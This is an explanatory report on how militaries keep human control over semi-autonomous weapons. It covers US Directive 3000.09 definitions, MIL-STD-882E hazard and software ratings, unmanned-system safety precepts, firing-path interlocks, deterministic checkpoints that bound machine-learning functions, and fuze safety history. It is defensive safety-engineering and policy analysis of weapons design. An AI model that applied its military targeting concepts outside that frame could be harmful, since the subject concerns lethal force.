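# Human Control of Semi-Autonomous Weapons: Hardware Interlocks, Operator Intervention and Situational Awareness

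## What a semi-autonomous weapon is and what its operator controls

A semi-autonomous weapon can carry out much of an attack by itself, but only against targets that a person has chosen. Homing missiles are the familiar example. A crew picks the target, and the missile steers itself there after launch. Some armed drones are also semi-autonomous. Their software can spot vehicles, follow them and fly the last stretch of an attack, but the crew chooses which vehicle to hit. Semi-autonomous weapons fall between munitions that a person steers all the way to the target and autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets.

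Human control of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on one decision, the choice of what to attack. Engineers protect that decision with physical barriers in the weapon's firing path, and with controls and displays that keep the operator informed. How much these safeguards can achieve depends on which parts of an attack the operator controls, which the official definitions do not fully settle.

### The official definitions

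The most widely used definitions in American debate come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons by who selects the target, and it defines "target selection" narrowly as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Selecting a tank means singling it out as the one to attack, which is a separate step from finding it or recognizing it as a tank.

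A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks, and not a general class or type of target, like every tank of one model. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters from the early 1990s, arguably fitted that description, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

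Operator-supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon. They select and engage targets by themselves, but they are designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has malfunctioned.

One of the two main definitions depends on what the weapon's users intend, and the other on what the weapon can do. A weapon that can select its own targets, but whose users do not intend it to, seems to fit both.

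The Department of Defense also defines the unintended engagements and failures that the safeguards are meant to prevent. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A failure is any actual or perceived loss of the system's intended function. Possible causes include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and degraded communications, though the directive has no clause on what a weapon must do when its link to the operator drops. The department wants unintended engagements reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it expressly rejects the goal of eliminating the risk by never firing.

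### One engagement in order

Suppose a crew at a ground station is operating an armed drone over a road, and an enemy rocket launcher is moving along it. The attack has nine steps. The right-hand column shows how the Department of Defense's definitions divide the work and what they don't cover.

| Step | What happens | Who may do it in a semi-autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks up something warm on the road | Machine |
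| Track | Software follows the object from image to image | Machine |
| Identify | Software labels the object a probable rocket launcher and cues it to the crew | Machine, and the crew can check the label |
| Select | The operator singles out this vehicle as the one to attack | Operator |
| Approve | The operator consents to the attack by a deliberate act at a control | Operator |
| Arm | The missile becomes able to fire | The directive does not assign this step |
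| Fire | The missile leaves the drone | Machine may choose the moment, once the operator has selected the target |
| Guide | The missile homes in on the vehicle | Machine |
| Assess | The crew looks at what the missile hit | The directive does not assign this step |

The directive does not mention approval as a separate step. Because it defines selection as identification "for engagement", an operator who selects a target in that sense has already decided to attack it. Engineers have good reason to separate marking a target from approving an attack. An operator may want to mark a vehicle only so that the camera keeps following it, and requiring a second, different action for approval guards against accidental input.

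The operator has to do surprisingly little of the firing. A machine may time the shot, so seconds or minutes can pass between the operator's decision and the launch, and the scene on the road may change in that time. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also does not require that the operator be able to call the weapon back. Only the definition of an operator-supervised weapon includes the ability to intervene, which compensates for the operator not choosing the target.

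A Department of Defense directive requires testing and training that give "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will complete an engagement within a time and an area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive's rules on the operator's interface also call for clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions.

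### In, on and out of the loop

Writers outside the department more often describe control by the person's place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person acts. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it attacks and nobody can stop it. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" most closely to the operator-supervised one.

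If the operator is distracted and does nothing, an in-the-loop weapon does not fire, but an on-the-loop weapon can fire without being stopped. These terms describe a stage of an attack as well as a type of weapon. A homing missile's crew, for example, is in the loop until launch but may be out of it for the whole flight.

The Department of Defense directive does not require a human in the loop, although it is commonly believed that American policy does. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The vagueness is deliberate. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations explained that the right level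 of judgment varies with the environment in which the weapon operates. A commander who sets the area, the hours and the kind of target, and then leaves an autonomous weapon to run, may well meet the standard.

Officials have gone further in public than the directive does. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The statement appeared in a report on the military's revised targeting doctrine, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon approved the revised doctrine in April without disclosing it publicly. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" but envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The official was describing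 current practice, which the department could change without violating the directive, as long as any new weapon passed the required reviews.

### Three cases that test the definition

A missile that locks on after launch is fired before its seeker, the sensor in its nose, has found a target. For example, a ship's crew might select an enemy vessel beyond the horizon. The missile flies toward the place where the vessel should be, then its seeker switches on and the missile homes in on what the seeker finds there. The Department of Defense counts this missile as a semi-autonomous weapon if the crew's tactics, techniques and procedures "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets inside its "acquisition basket" (the region in which it can pick up a target) are the ones the operator selected.

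A procedure can only reduce the probability that the missile hits the wrong ship. The crew can study the shipping in the area and hold fire if it looks crowded, but an interlock can't protect a freighter that sails into the basket after launch. The interlock can hold the missile back until the crew has consented and the missile is clear of the launching ship, but both conditions are met long before the seeker switches on. The freighter's safety depends on how good the crew's information is and how old it has become.

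The operator may select a target group, such as a particular formation of tanks, which the weapon's cameras and software then have to find. Just Security describes an example in which aerial reconnaissance detects a tank formation and a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. According to the article, letting the swarm hunt for single tanks in the area that supposedly belonged to the group would arguably break the chain of human judgment that made the group a legitimate selection. The article also notes that the directive does not make clear how tightly bound a group must be.

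Image-recognition software typically works by type: it can report that an object looks like a certain model of tank. The directive states explicitly that a type is not a specific target group. To tie the object to the group that the operator chose, the weapon needs information besides appearance, such as an unbroken track from the moment of selection, or a place and time so narrow that no other tank could plausibly be there. Once the track breaks and the area widens, the weapon is attacking a class of target and is effectively an autonomous weapon. The general rule on time and area suggests that the swarm should then stop or refer back to the operator, which it can do only with a working radio link.

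In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final target groups by hand on their screens. But according to Just Security, each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the pilot's signal, identify and prioritize targets with onboard vision, and detonate automatically on impact. Parked aircraft on a known airfield are close to the best case for dividing control this way, because neither the aircraft nor their surroundings are likely to move.

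Some weapons have a setting that switches them between semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. For purposes of approval, the Department of Defense treats such a weapon as autonomous, even if its users expect to need the autonomous mode only rarely. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, they also want proof that the system can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

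A weapon with no autonomous mode is exempt from this review. The directive doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that the operator of a two-mode weapon controls target selection only while the weapon is in semi-autonomous mode.

The senior review does not apply to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, if they select and engage only equipment. Similar exceptions cover weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

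Classification is harder when a weapon could select its own targets but no one intends it to do so in any of its modes. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril may be an example. Just Security reports that they could count as autonomous by some metrics, and that Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage or abort. The exemption from senior review depends on how the weapon's modes "are intended to function", so a drone operated this way would seem to qualify for it. The Department of Defense requires officials to document this judgment, and tells commanders not to use or modify a weapon in ways that go beyond it without new approval. These controls are procedural, and outsiders can hardly check them. A 2021 United Nations report described the Kargu-2, a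 Turkish attack drone, being used in Libya without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and states that a human operator fully performs its strike missions.

### Where the definitions stood in late 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to update the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. A search found no revised text, though the department may have issued one. The 2023 definitions remain the ones to use until a new text is public.

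The memorandum gives little indication of how the definitions might change. Its general policy is to speed up the adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers", and it calls for the updated directive to respect the chain of command. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An operator either in or on the loop would satisfy that definition.

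Congress has meanwhile considered putting firmer requirements into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense authorization bill would write the directive's review process into statute and spell out what human judgment requires. Liang lists the elements: supervision by human operators, a method of intervening or terminating, fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected its targets. If these rules reached semi-autonomous weapons, the method of termination would be a problem for fire-and-forget missiles, which may have none. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither was law by mid-November 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing on defense policy, the House had passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212,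 the Senate had not taken up its own, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise that Congress would have to enact before January 3, 2027, or start again.

### The interlock and the operator's awareness

In all three cases the operator's choice depends heavily on intentions and procedures. A hardware interlock physically enforces part of that choice. In the drone example, the missile cannot arm until the barrier receives the crew's consent. A well-designed barrier receives that consent without relying on the targeting software, so if a coding error produces a command to fire before the crew has consented, the missile does not launch.

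The operator has to judge whether to consent to an attack, because the interlock cannot. This takes situational awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. For example, a few seconds before approving the attack, the drone's operator might notice a second vehicle on the road, which is the first level. At the second level, she understands that it is a bus with passengers and that it is catching up with the launcher. At the third, she foresees that the two will be side by side when the missile arrives, so she withholds her consent. If she reached only the first two levels and did not work out where the bus would be in twenty seconds, she would approve the strike.

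The interlock and the operator's awareness each guard against a failure that the other cannot prevent. If an electrical fault or a stray command can fire the missile without the operator, it may launch even though she is alert and has refused consent. An interlock that works as designed will still open if she mistakes a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile and approves the shot, because she has consented and the stated conditions are met. It is unclear whether the directive would call the result an unintended engagement, since she did intend to hit the object on her display.

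## How safety engineers decide how much protection is needed

Every barrier in a weapon's firing path adds cost and weight and can fail, so safety engineers have to decide how much protection is enough. American weapon programs follow the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E. The standard can apply to anything the department buys, and the department's Directive 3000.09 requires it for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

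Under the standard, engineers identify a hazard, rate the severity and probability of the accident it could cause, and read the level of risk from a table. They then reduce the risk and verify that the reduction worked. An official with the proper authority must accept any remaining risk before the program exposes people or equipment to it.

### Rating a hazard

A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which the standard defines as an unintended event that causes death, injury or damage. Suppose a ground crew is loading a missile onto a drone. A worn cable that could short-circuit and feed current to the missile's motor is a hazard, and a resulting launch that kills one of the crew is a mishap.

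The standard has four severity categories. A catastrophic mishap could kill or totally disable someone, cause significant, irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. A critical one could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put three people in the hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause a lost day of work or at least $100,000 in damage, and anything smaller is negligible. The top category has no upper limit, so a launch that kills one mechanic gets the same rating as one that kills forty people.

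Probability has six levels, which the standard describes in words. An appendix adds example figures, shown here with the resulting levels of risk.

| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
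| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (cannot happen) | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

A hazard that could kill someone is always rated Medium or higher unless the designers remove it altogether. Under the standard, no amount of training, warnings or protective equipment counts as removing a hazard.

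The figures mean little unless the program states their unit. The standard allows several, including flight hours, missile firings and the life of one item. If a drone has a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental launch in each flight hour and flies for 10,000 hours, the chance over its life is about one in a hundred. The risk is Serious when measured per flight hour but High when measured over the drone's life. Programs must document the numerical definitions they use, and readers should check the unit before interpreting a claim of "one in a million".

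A program with a High risk can continue if an official signs to accept that risk. A separate instruction specifies which officials can do this, but the standard itself requires a representative of the weapon's users to agree formally before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. If field experience later shows that the risk is greater than the engineers thought, the officials must decide again whether to accept it.

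The Department of Defense appears to regard a mandatory risk table, and a rule that officials must approve a risk before people face it, as essential parts of a safety standard. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes a search for a civilian standard that could replace MIL-STD-882E. The group started with 31 candidates and found one that looked viable, but then rejected it. Its faults included the lack of both requirements. The military standard also has many faults, and DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a review had found 62 gaps in it. A new edition was under consideration, but the Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to the old one in a supplement dated May 1.

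The 2012 text is mainly about accidents, and a deliberate strike on the wrong vehicle does not fit it well. An amendment in September 2023 partly addressed this. Hales explains that it added a definition of civilian harm and included requirements for reducing such harm among those a program should identify at the start. The Pentagon plan that ordered the amendment had listed some features for safety reviews to consider, including a way to abort an attack after launch.

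### Why barriers rank above warnings and training

When engineers cannot eliminate a hazard, the Department of Defense wants them to reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. Its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks the possible measures from most to least effective in an "order of precedence". The examples here apply this order to the missile and its loading crew.

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material. A drone that carries only cameras cannot launch a missile at its ground crew.
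2. Alter the design so that the mishap becomes less likely or less severe. A motor might need far more energy to ignite than a stray current could supply.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the sequence of events or reduce the risk. A hardware interlock belongs here.
4. Add warning devices, such as a light that shows the crew that the missile has power.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, such as a rule against standing in front of the missile.

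The standard gives little justification for this order, but the reasons are fairly clear. An interlock works the same way on the hundredth loading as on the first. A warning light helps only if someone notices it and has time to react, and a short circuit may leave no time. A procedure works only if tired people remember it and new people learn it. Trained people are still worth having alongside an interlock because they can deal with situations that no designer foresaw. But where a mishap could be catastrophic or critical, the standard advises against relying on signs, procedures and training alone.

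By this ranking, passing ships have weak protection from a missile that locks on after launch, because it rests on the crew's procedures.

The order of precedence ranks the kinds of remedy by preference, but it does not specify how many barriers a Serious hazard needs. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard, similarly criticizes the military standard for providing little definition of the measures required at each level of risk.

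### How the standard grades software

Engineers can use the history of similar switches to estimate how often a switch will fail. They usually have no such history for software, because so much of it is specific to one application. The standard therefore replaces probability with how much control the software has over the hazard. The right-hand column shows the work required when the mishap could be catastrophic.

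| Category | What the software does | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Same as category 1 |
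| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, with redundant, independent safeguards | Analyze requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| 4. Influential | Gives the operator information for decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | Analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
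| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazards and supplies no safety information | None |

"Semi-autonomous" here describes software, not who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore contain category 1 software, such as the program that steers a fire-and-forget missile.

If the drone's fire-control software can launch a missile on its own, it belongs in category 1, and the program must analyze its code. The designers could add redundant, independent safeguards, so that the software can only request a launch and the operator completes the command with a separate action. The software then drops to category 3, and the standard no longer requires the code analysis. If a safeguard can step in in time, but only after the software has acted, the software belongs in category 2, which requires as much work as category 1 if someone could die.

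In return for this relief, the designers have to show that the barrier works. They gain less if the barrier contains a complex programmable chip, because such chips count as software under the standard and the barrier would need a grade of its own.

Display software can also fall into category 2. If a screen has to alert the operator in time to prevent a fatal launch, its software needs the same scrutiny as software that fires the weapon.

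A program can skip the required work, but it must then record the risk. For the most critical software, it must record the risk as High, and the program manager has to decide whether to pay for the work or prepare a case for accepting that risk.

An optional appendix gives another way to rate a software defect, based on how many interlocks or human actions remain to prevent it from causing a catastrophic or critical mishap. If no independent interlock remains, the risk is High. One remaining interlock or human action makes it Serious, two make it Medium and three make it Low. This scale counts a human action the same as an interlock, which is hard to reconcile with the order of precedence. An operator who presses the consent button out of habit provides much less protection than an interlock does.

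The software section of MIL-STD-882E draws on an American handbook and on AOP-52, the NATO publication on software safety in munitions, according to NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a conference briefing on the standard. The main difference is that AOP-52 is guidance, while the core of MIL-STD-882E binds a contractor once the contract includes it.

### The precepts for unmanned systems

MIL-STD-882E is a general method, and it contains no list of what can go wrong with an armed drone. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) supplies a starting point with five example mishaps:

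- abnormal operation or degraded performance
- inadvertent firing or release of a weapon
- firing on an unintended target
- damage to the system from its own weapon
- a vehicle collision

An interlock mainly addresses the second of these, and the operator's awareness mainly addresses the third.

The guide offers 36 precepts for preventing such mishaps. Nine are programmatic and concern how managers run the project. One of these is that the design should not allow anyone to subvert an authorized human's command of the system. Twelve are operational, such as loading and energizing weapons as late as possible. The other 15 concern design, such as providing an abort function that takes the system to a safe state.

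Under one of the guide's operational precepts, weapons should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of a "control entity" under criteria that the operator has set or verified beforehand. The guide defines a control entity as a person or software. A weapons program could therefore follow the precept and still let software give the final consent under those criteria.

The precepts are advice, so a program manager can reject one. Programs should document which precepts they follow and give an engineering rationale for any deviation. The official who accepts risk should review how much risk the deviation adds.

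### From a hazard to a testable requirement

An accidental launch during loading could kill someone, so its severity is Catastrophic. Suppose an early design lets a single command from the fire-control computer launch the missile, and the engineers rate the probability of an accidental launch as Occasional. The risk is then High. If they can reduce the probability to Improbable, the risk falls to Medium, the lowest level possible without eliminating the hazard.

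The relevant design precept is that the system should prevent unintended firing. No tester can check that as it stands, because it doesn't describe what the weapon must do or under what conditions. The Department of Defense goes into more detail in the guide's appendix. Firing should take at least two independent messages in the correct order, each the result of a separate action by the controller. The two messages should not both originate in the launching vehicle. Each weapon should also have its own identifier and respond only to commands that contain it. From this, a program might write the following requirement:

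> The missile shall not fire unless it has received a valid arm message and then a valid fire message, each containing the missile's identifier and generated by a separate operator action.

Testers can check this with an inert missile. They can send the fire message without the arm message, reverse the order, or address both messages to the missile on the other wing. If the test missile responds to any of these, the design has failed. A second requirement would follow the guide in keeping electrical power isolated from the firing circuits until someone intends to fire. Inspectors can verify that on the drone itself.

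### What testing can and cannot show

Passing these tests shows that the missile handles certain wrong commands correctly. It is very weak evidence that an accidental launch is Improbable.

Suppose the missile has the same probability *p* of firing by mistake in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, engineers look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

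(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. After 3,000, they can be confident that it is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million trials, or nearly six years of testing at one trial a minute, day and night. If the missile fails once during testing, they need about 4.7 million trials.

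The trials must also resemble real use. Engineers could run three million trials in a quiet laboratory without learning how a worn cable behaves on a wet runway.

The standard allows programs to verify a safeguard by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, but for very rare failures they must rely mostly on analysis. In one method, the fault tree, engineers start with the unwanted launch and work backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They can test a single component far more often than a whole missile, so they calculate the missile's risk from the failure rates of its parts. If the calculation wrongly assumes that the parts fail independently, it may greatly underestimate the risk. Inspection only confirms that the factory built the missile that the engineers analyzed.

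Machine learning makes it harder to decide how much protection is needed. The Precepts Guide says that a learned function may have no specification to verify it against, and that no finite amount of testing is certain to reveal everything it might do. If the software keeps learning after the tests, the results may no longer apply. The guide says the software analysis MIL-STD-882E now requires will probably become insufficient for autonomous functions.

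It suggests placing a "deterministic checkpoint" between a learned function and its effects. This can be a person, or conventional software that behaves predictably. In a semi-autonomous mode, the checkpoint compares the machine's plan with fixed bounds and passes the result to the operator, who decides whether to go ahead. Engineers can verify the checkpoint even if they cannot verify the learned function. But the checkpoint can enforce only the bounds written into it, so if the drone mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher inside the approved area, the plan will pass the check.

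Programs also change their software after testing it. The Department of Defense requires that any change made to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon after its initial operational tests be tested. Its Directive 3000.09 also requires programs to watch for changes in the design or operating environment that call for more testing. An appendix to MIL-STD-882E lists regression testing as one option, in which testers repeat some or all of the earlier tests on the new version.

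On a strict reading of the 3/*n* rule, engineers must restart the count of trials from zero when they change a missile. They can keep the earlier evidence if they show that the change cannot affect the firing path. This is much easier to show when the barrier is physically separate from the software they changed.

### The 2026 limit on repeat safety reviews

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on September 28, 2026, to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov reports that the memorandum bars the military services from repeating a weapon safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The services must draw on test results and clearances that other services or agencies already have, and a joint task force coordinates the reviews. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the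 longer paperwork continues.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance dated November 5. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), a footnote in that copy attributes the correction to wording about a deputy general counsel. The rule on safety reviews seems unaffected.

There is a good case for the rule. Unauthorized drones have been flying over American bases in growing numbers, and a base goes without the new system's protection while it waits months for a second review. If the Army has already examined an interceptor, a Navy review of the same interceptor for the same job may add little except delay. The rule also has a precedent in the Department of Defense's joint review process for weapons that several services use.

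The exception is risky because finding out whether a change creates new risk is often the purpose of a safety review. The published accounts also do not make clear who decides that a change is material. An update that helps an interceptor recognize smaller drones may change little code, but the new version might also mistake birds or light aircraft for targets. The meaning of "same use" matters just as much, because an interceptor that is safe on a desert range could drop debris on houses near a base in a city. By skipping a second review, the services also lose the chance for a fresh team to catch a hazard that the first team missed, even if nothing has changed.

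The memorandum also gives officials an incentive to let doubtful cases through. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and Vincent reports that officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Approvals leave a record too, because MIL-STD-882E requires someone to formally accept the remaining risk. But an official who is unsure whether an update is material will find it easier to say it isn't.

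Directive 3000.09 gives some protection, because it still requires programs to test changes to any autonomous or semi-autonomous counter-drone weapon. But a test can miss a hazard that nobody thought to look for, and finding such hazards is the reviewers' job. The rule would be safer if every review recorded the exact software version and conditions of use it covered, so that the next service could check whether its own case was the same.

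## How a hardware interlock keeps a weapon from firing

A drone's missile launches when electric current reaches the igniter in the missile's motor. Engineers call the route from the power supply to the igniter the firing path. A hardware interlock places physical barriers along this path, and the motor can ignite only when all of them are open at the same time.

For the drone and the rocket launcher on the road, the firing path might have five barriers. Real weapons may combine some of them or put them in a different order.

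| Barrier | What goes in | What it checks | What comes out | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity from the drone and a request to prepare the missile | The drone is in flight and in combat mode | Power for the firing circuits | The circuits stay dead |
| Consent | A signal from the operator's approval control | The signal is valid and recent, and it names this missile | Permission to arm | The barrier treats consent as absent |
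| Arming | Permission to arm and a separate arm message | Both are present, and the message is valid | A missile that is able to fire | The missile stays unarmed |
| Direction | The drone's position and heading, and a map of no-fire zones | The missile's path is clear of the drone and of friendly forces | Clearance to fire | The barrier withholds clearance |
| Fire command | A fire message | It came after the arm message, and the other barriers are open | Current to the igniter | No current flows, and the message expires |

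A stray fire command cannot fire the weapon as long as one of the other barriers is in place. This matters in a semi-autonomous weapon because the command may come from software that times the shot, and nobody can test that software completely.

The direction barrier protects the drone and friendly forces but does little for bystanders near the target. In its Precepts Guide for unmanned systems, the Department of Defense recommends that designers define zones where a weapon may not point or fire, and enforce them with physical or software stops. In one of the guide's example mishaps, a vehicle uses the wrong no-fire area and shoots into its own structure. Someone therefore has to verify the no-fire zones as well as the barrier.

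### Design rules for each barrier

The first rule is to keep energy out of the firing circuits until the crew needs it. A worn cable that shorts during loading then has no current to pass on.

Barriers should also default to safe, as train brakes do. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so they engage if a hose bursts. Similarly, a barrier that needs a steady signal to stay open will close if the signal stops for any reason.

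Designers have to decide what "safe" means in each phase of a mission. An armed missile is unsafe on the runway, but the Department of Defense considers it a safe state while the drone is engaging a target. A badly chosen safe state can cause problems. The guide describes an unmanned boat that went into its preset safe state after its steering cable snapped, then circled until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have worked better.

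Arming and firing should require separate actions. Some ground robots carry smoke grenades, and the guide's example design requires several actions to launch one, so bumping the fire control does not set it off. The launching vehicle may not send both the arm and fire messages itself, so one malfunctioning computer on board cannot both arm and fire the weapon.

Crews need to know the arming barrier's actual position, which may differ from the one last commanded. Suppose the drone lands with its missile still attached. The crew has sent the command to disarm it, but the barrier has stuck open. If the display only repeats the command, it shows "safe", and a mechanic may approach an armed missile. The Department of Defense wants systems to report their actual status as well as the commanded one, and wants crews to treat a system as unsafe until they have verified that it is safe.

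These safeguards can fail when a drone switches from training to combat mode or restarts in flight, because it may no longer have a correct record of its state. The guide therefore calls for the system to start with its weapons disabled, verify that it is in a safe state before changing modes, and reject any command that is not valid in the current mode. For example, designers can disable fire-control messages in training mode so that an exercise command cannot reach a live weapon.

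These rules make the weapon less reliable. If each of the five barriers wrongly stays closed once in 100 missions, and the faults are independent, the missile will fail to carry out a legitimate command about one time in 20. A crew under attack may die as a result, so designers cannot simply keep adding barriers.

### Separating the barrier from the mission software

A hardware interlock gives little protection against a software fault if the same fault can release it. Engineers therefore try to make the interlock independent of the mission software, which flies the drone and finds targets, and they route the crew's consent signal around the targeting computer.

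The Department of Defense's guide is stricter about artificial intelligence (AI). It says that AI should not be able to subvert the safety features for arming and should not control the functions for engaging and firing.

Engineers achieve independence mainly by partitioning. Physical partitioning gives safety functions their own processor, wiring and power. Functional partitioning divides the software so that one part cannot interfere with another. A research aircraft described in the guide shows why this is necessary. Its flight-control computer crashed because code unrelated to safety had overwritten safety data in a shared memory. Nobody was hurt, because the failure happened during a ground test the day before a flight.

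*Improvements in and Relating to Weapon Control* (Wright, Hucker and Worrall, 2022), a patent application by the British arms company BAE Systems, applies partitioning to a drone that carries a warhead. The motors, navigation and radio use cheap commercial parts, while the weapon uses parts built and tested to military specifications. The fuze, which sets off the warhead, connects only to other military-grade parts. One of these, a fire controller, relays all commands to the fuze. If the fire controller fails, it cannot pass on a command that would detonate the warhead. The warhead also has its own battery, so the fuze does not depend on the battery that powers the motors.

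BAE Systems also has a commercial reason for this layout. Changing a single component in a military device can mean recertifying the whole device, which is slow and expensive. If the weapon is strictly separated from the drone, the manufacturer may be able to upgrade the drone without recertifying the weapon. With this separation, the fire controller is the only component that handles both kinds of traffic, so much of the safety case depends on it.

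American guidance on partitioning software became weaker during drafting. In *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, Fornoff (2018) presented a draft for the US Army under which unpredictable software and safety-critical software "shall be physically and functionally partitioned". The version published in 2021 says that safety-significant software "should be appropriately" partitioned, which leaves program managers to decide how much separation is appropriate.

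### Deterministic checkpoints

A hardware barrier can check only a few simple conditions, but a deterministic checkpoint between a learned function and its effects can check the machine's plan in more detail. The Department of Defense coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" in its Precepts Guide to cover several existing methods.

ASTM F3269-17, a civilian drone standard, lets a complex function, such as one produced by machine learning, fly the aircraft under a simpler, thoroughly verified safety monitor. If the aircraft approaches a limit, the monitor switches control to a predictable recovery function, which might level the wings and climb. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor detects problems in time and that the recovery function works.

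Before the plan goes to the operator for consent, the checkpoint in the drone example might also verify that the software has tracked the vehicle continuously. In an operator-supervised weapon, the reviewer at the checkpoint decides only whether to intervene.

The guide's definition lets a person serve as a deterministic checkpoint, even though people are not deterministic. Fornoff explained in 2018 that the human checks the bounds in semi-autonomous operation, and that separate bounding software has to check them in real time once the human is out of the loop. Engineers cannot verify a tired operator against a specification the way they can verify that software, so a weapon whose only checkpoint is a person loses much of the benefit that the guide claims for deterministic checkpoints.

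A software checkpoint can fail like any other software. It complements the hardware barriers, which stay closed without human consent regardless of the checkpoint's result.

### Lessons from fuzes and nuclear weapons

Fuze designers learned many of these principles first. Until the end of World War I, fuzes mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to going off by accident, according to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a briefing on the history and practice of fuze testing. During World War II, designers began to require two independent "environments" before a fuze could arm. An environment is a physical condition that the weapon should meet only after launch, such as the acceleration and spin of an artillery shell. A shell dropped from a truck gets a jolt but not the rapid spin, so it does not arm.

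The current US military standard for fuzes is *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017). The previous edition, *MIL-STD-1316E*, allowed at most one safety failure in a million fuzes before the intentional start of the arming sequence. It also required an electrically fired fuze to drain its firing energy within 30 minutes of a failure, which lowers the risk to anyone who later finds the dud.

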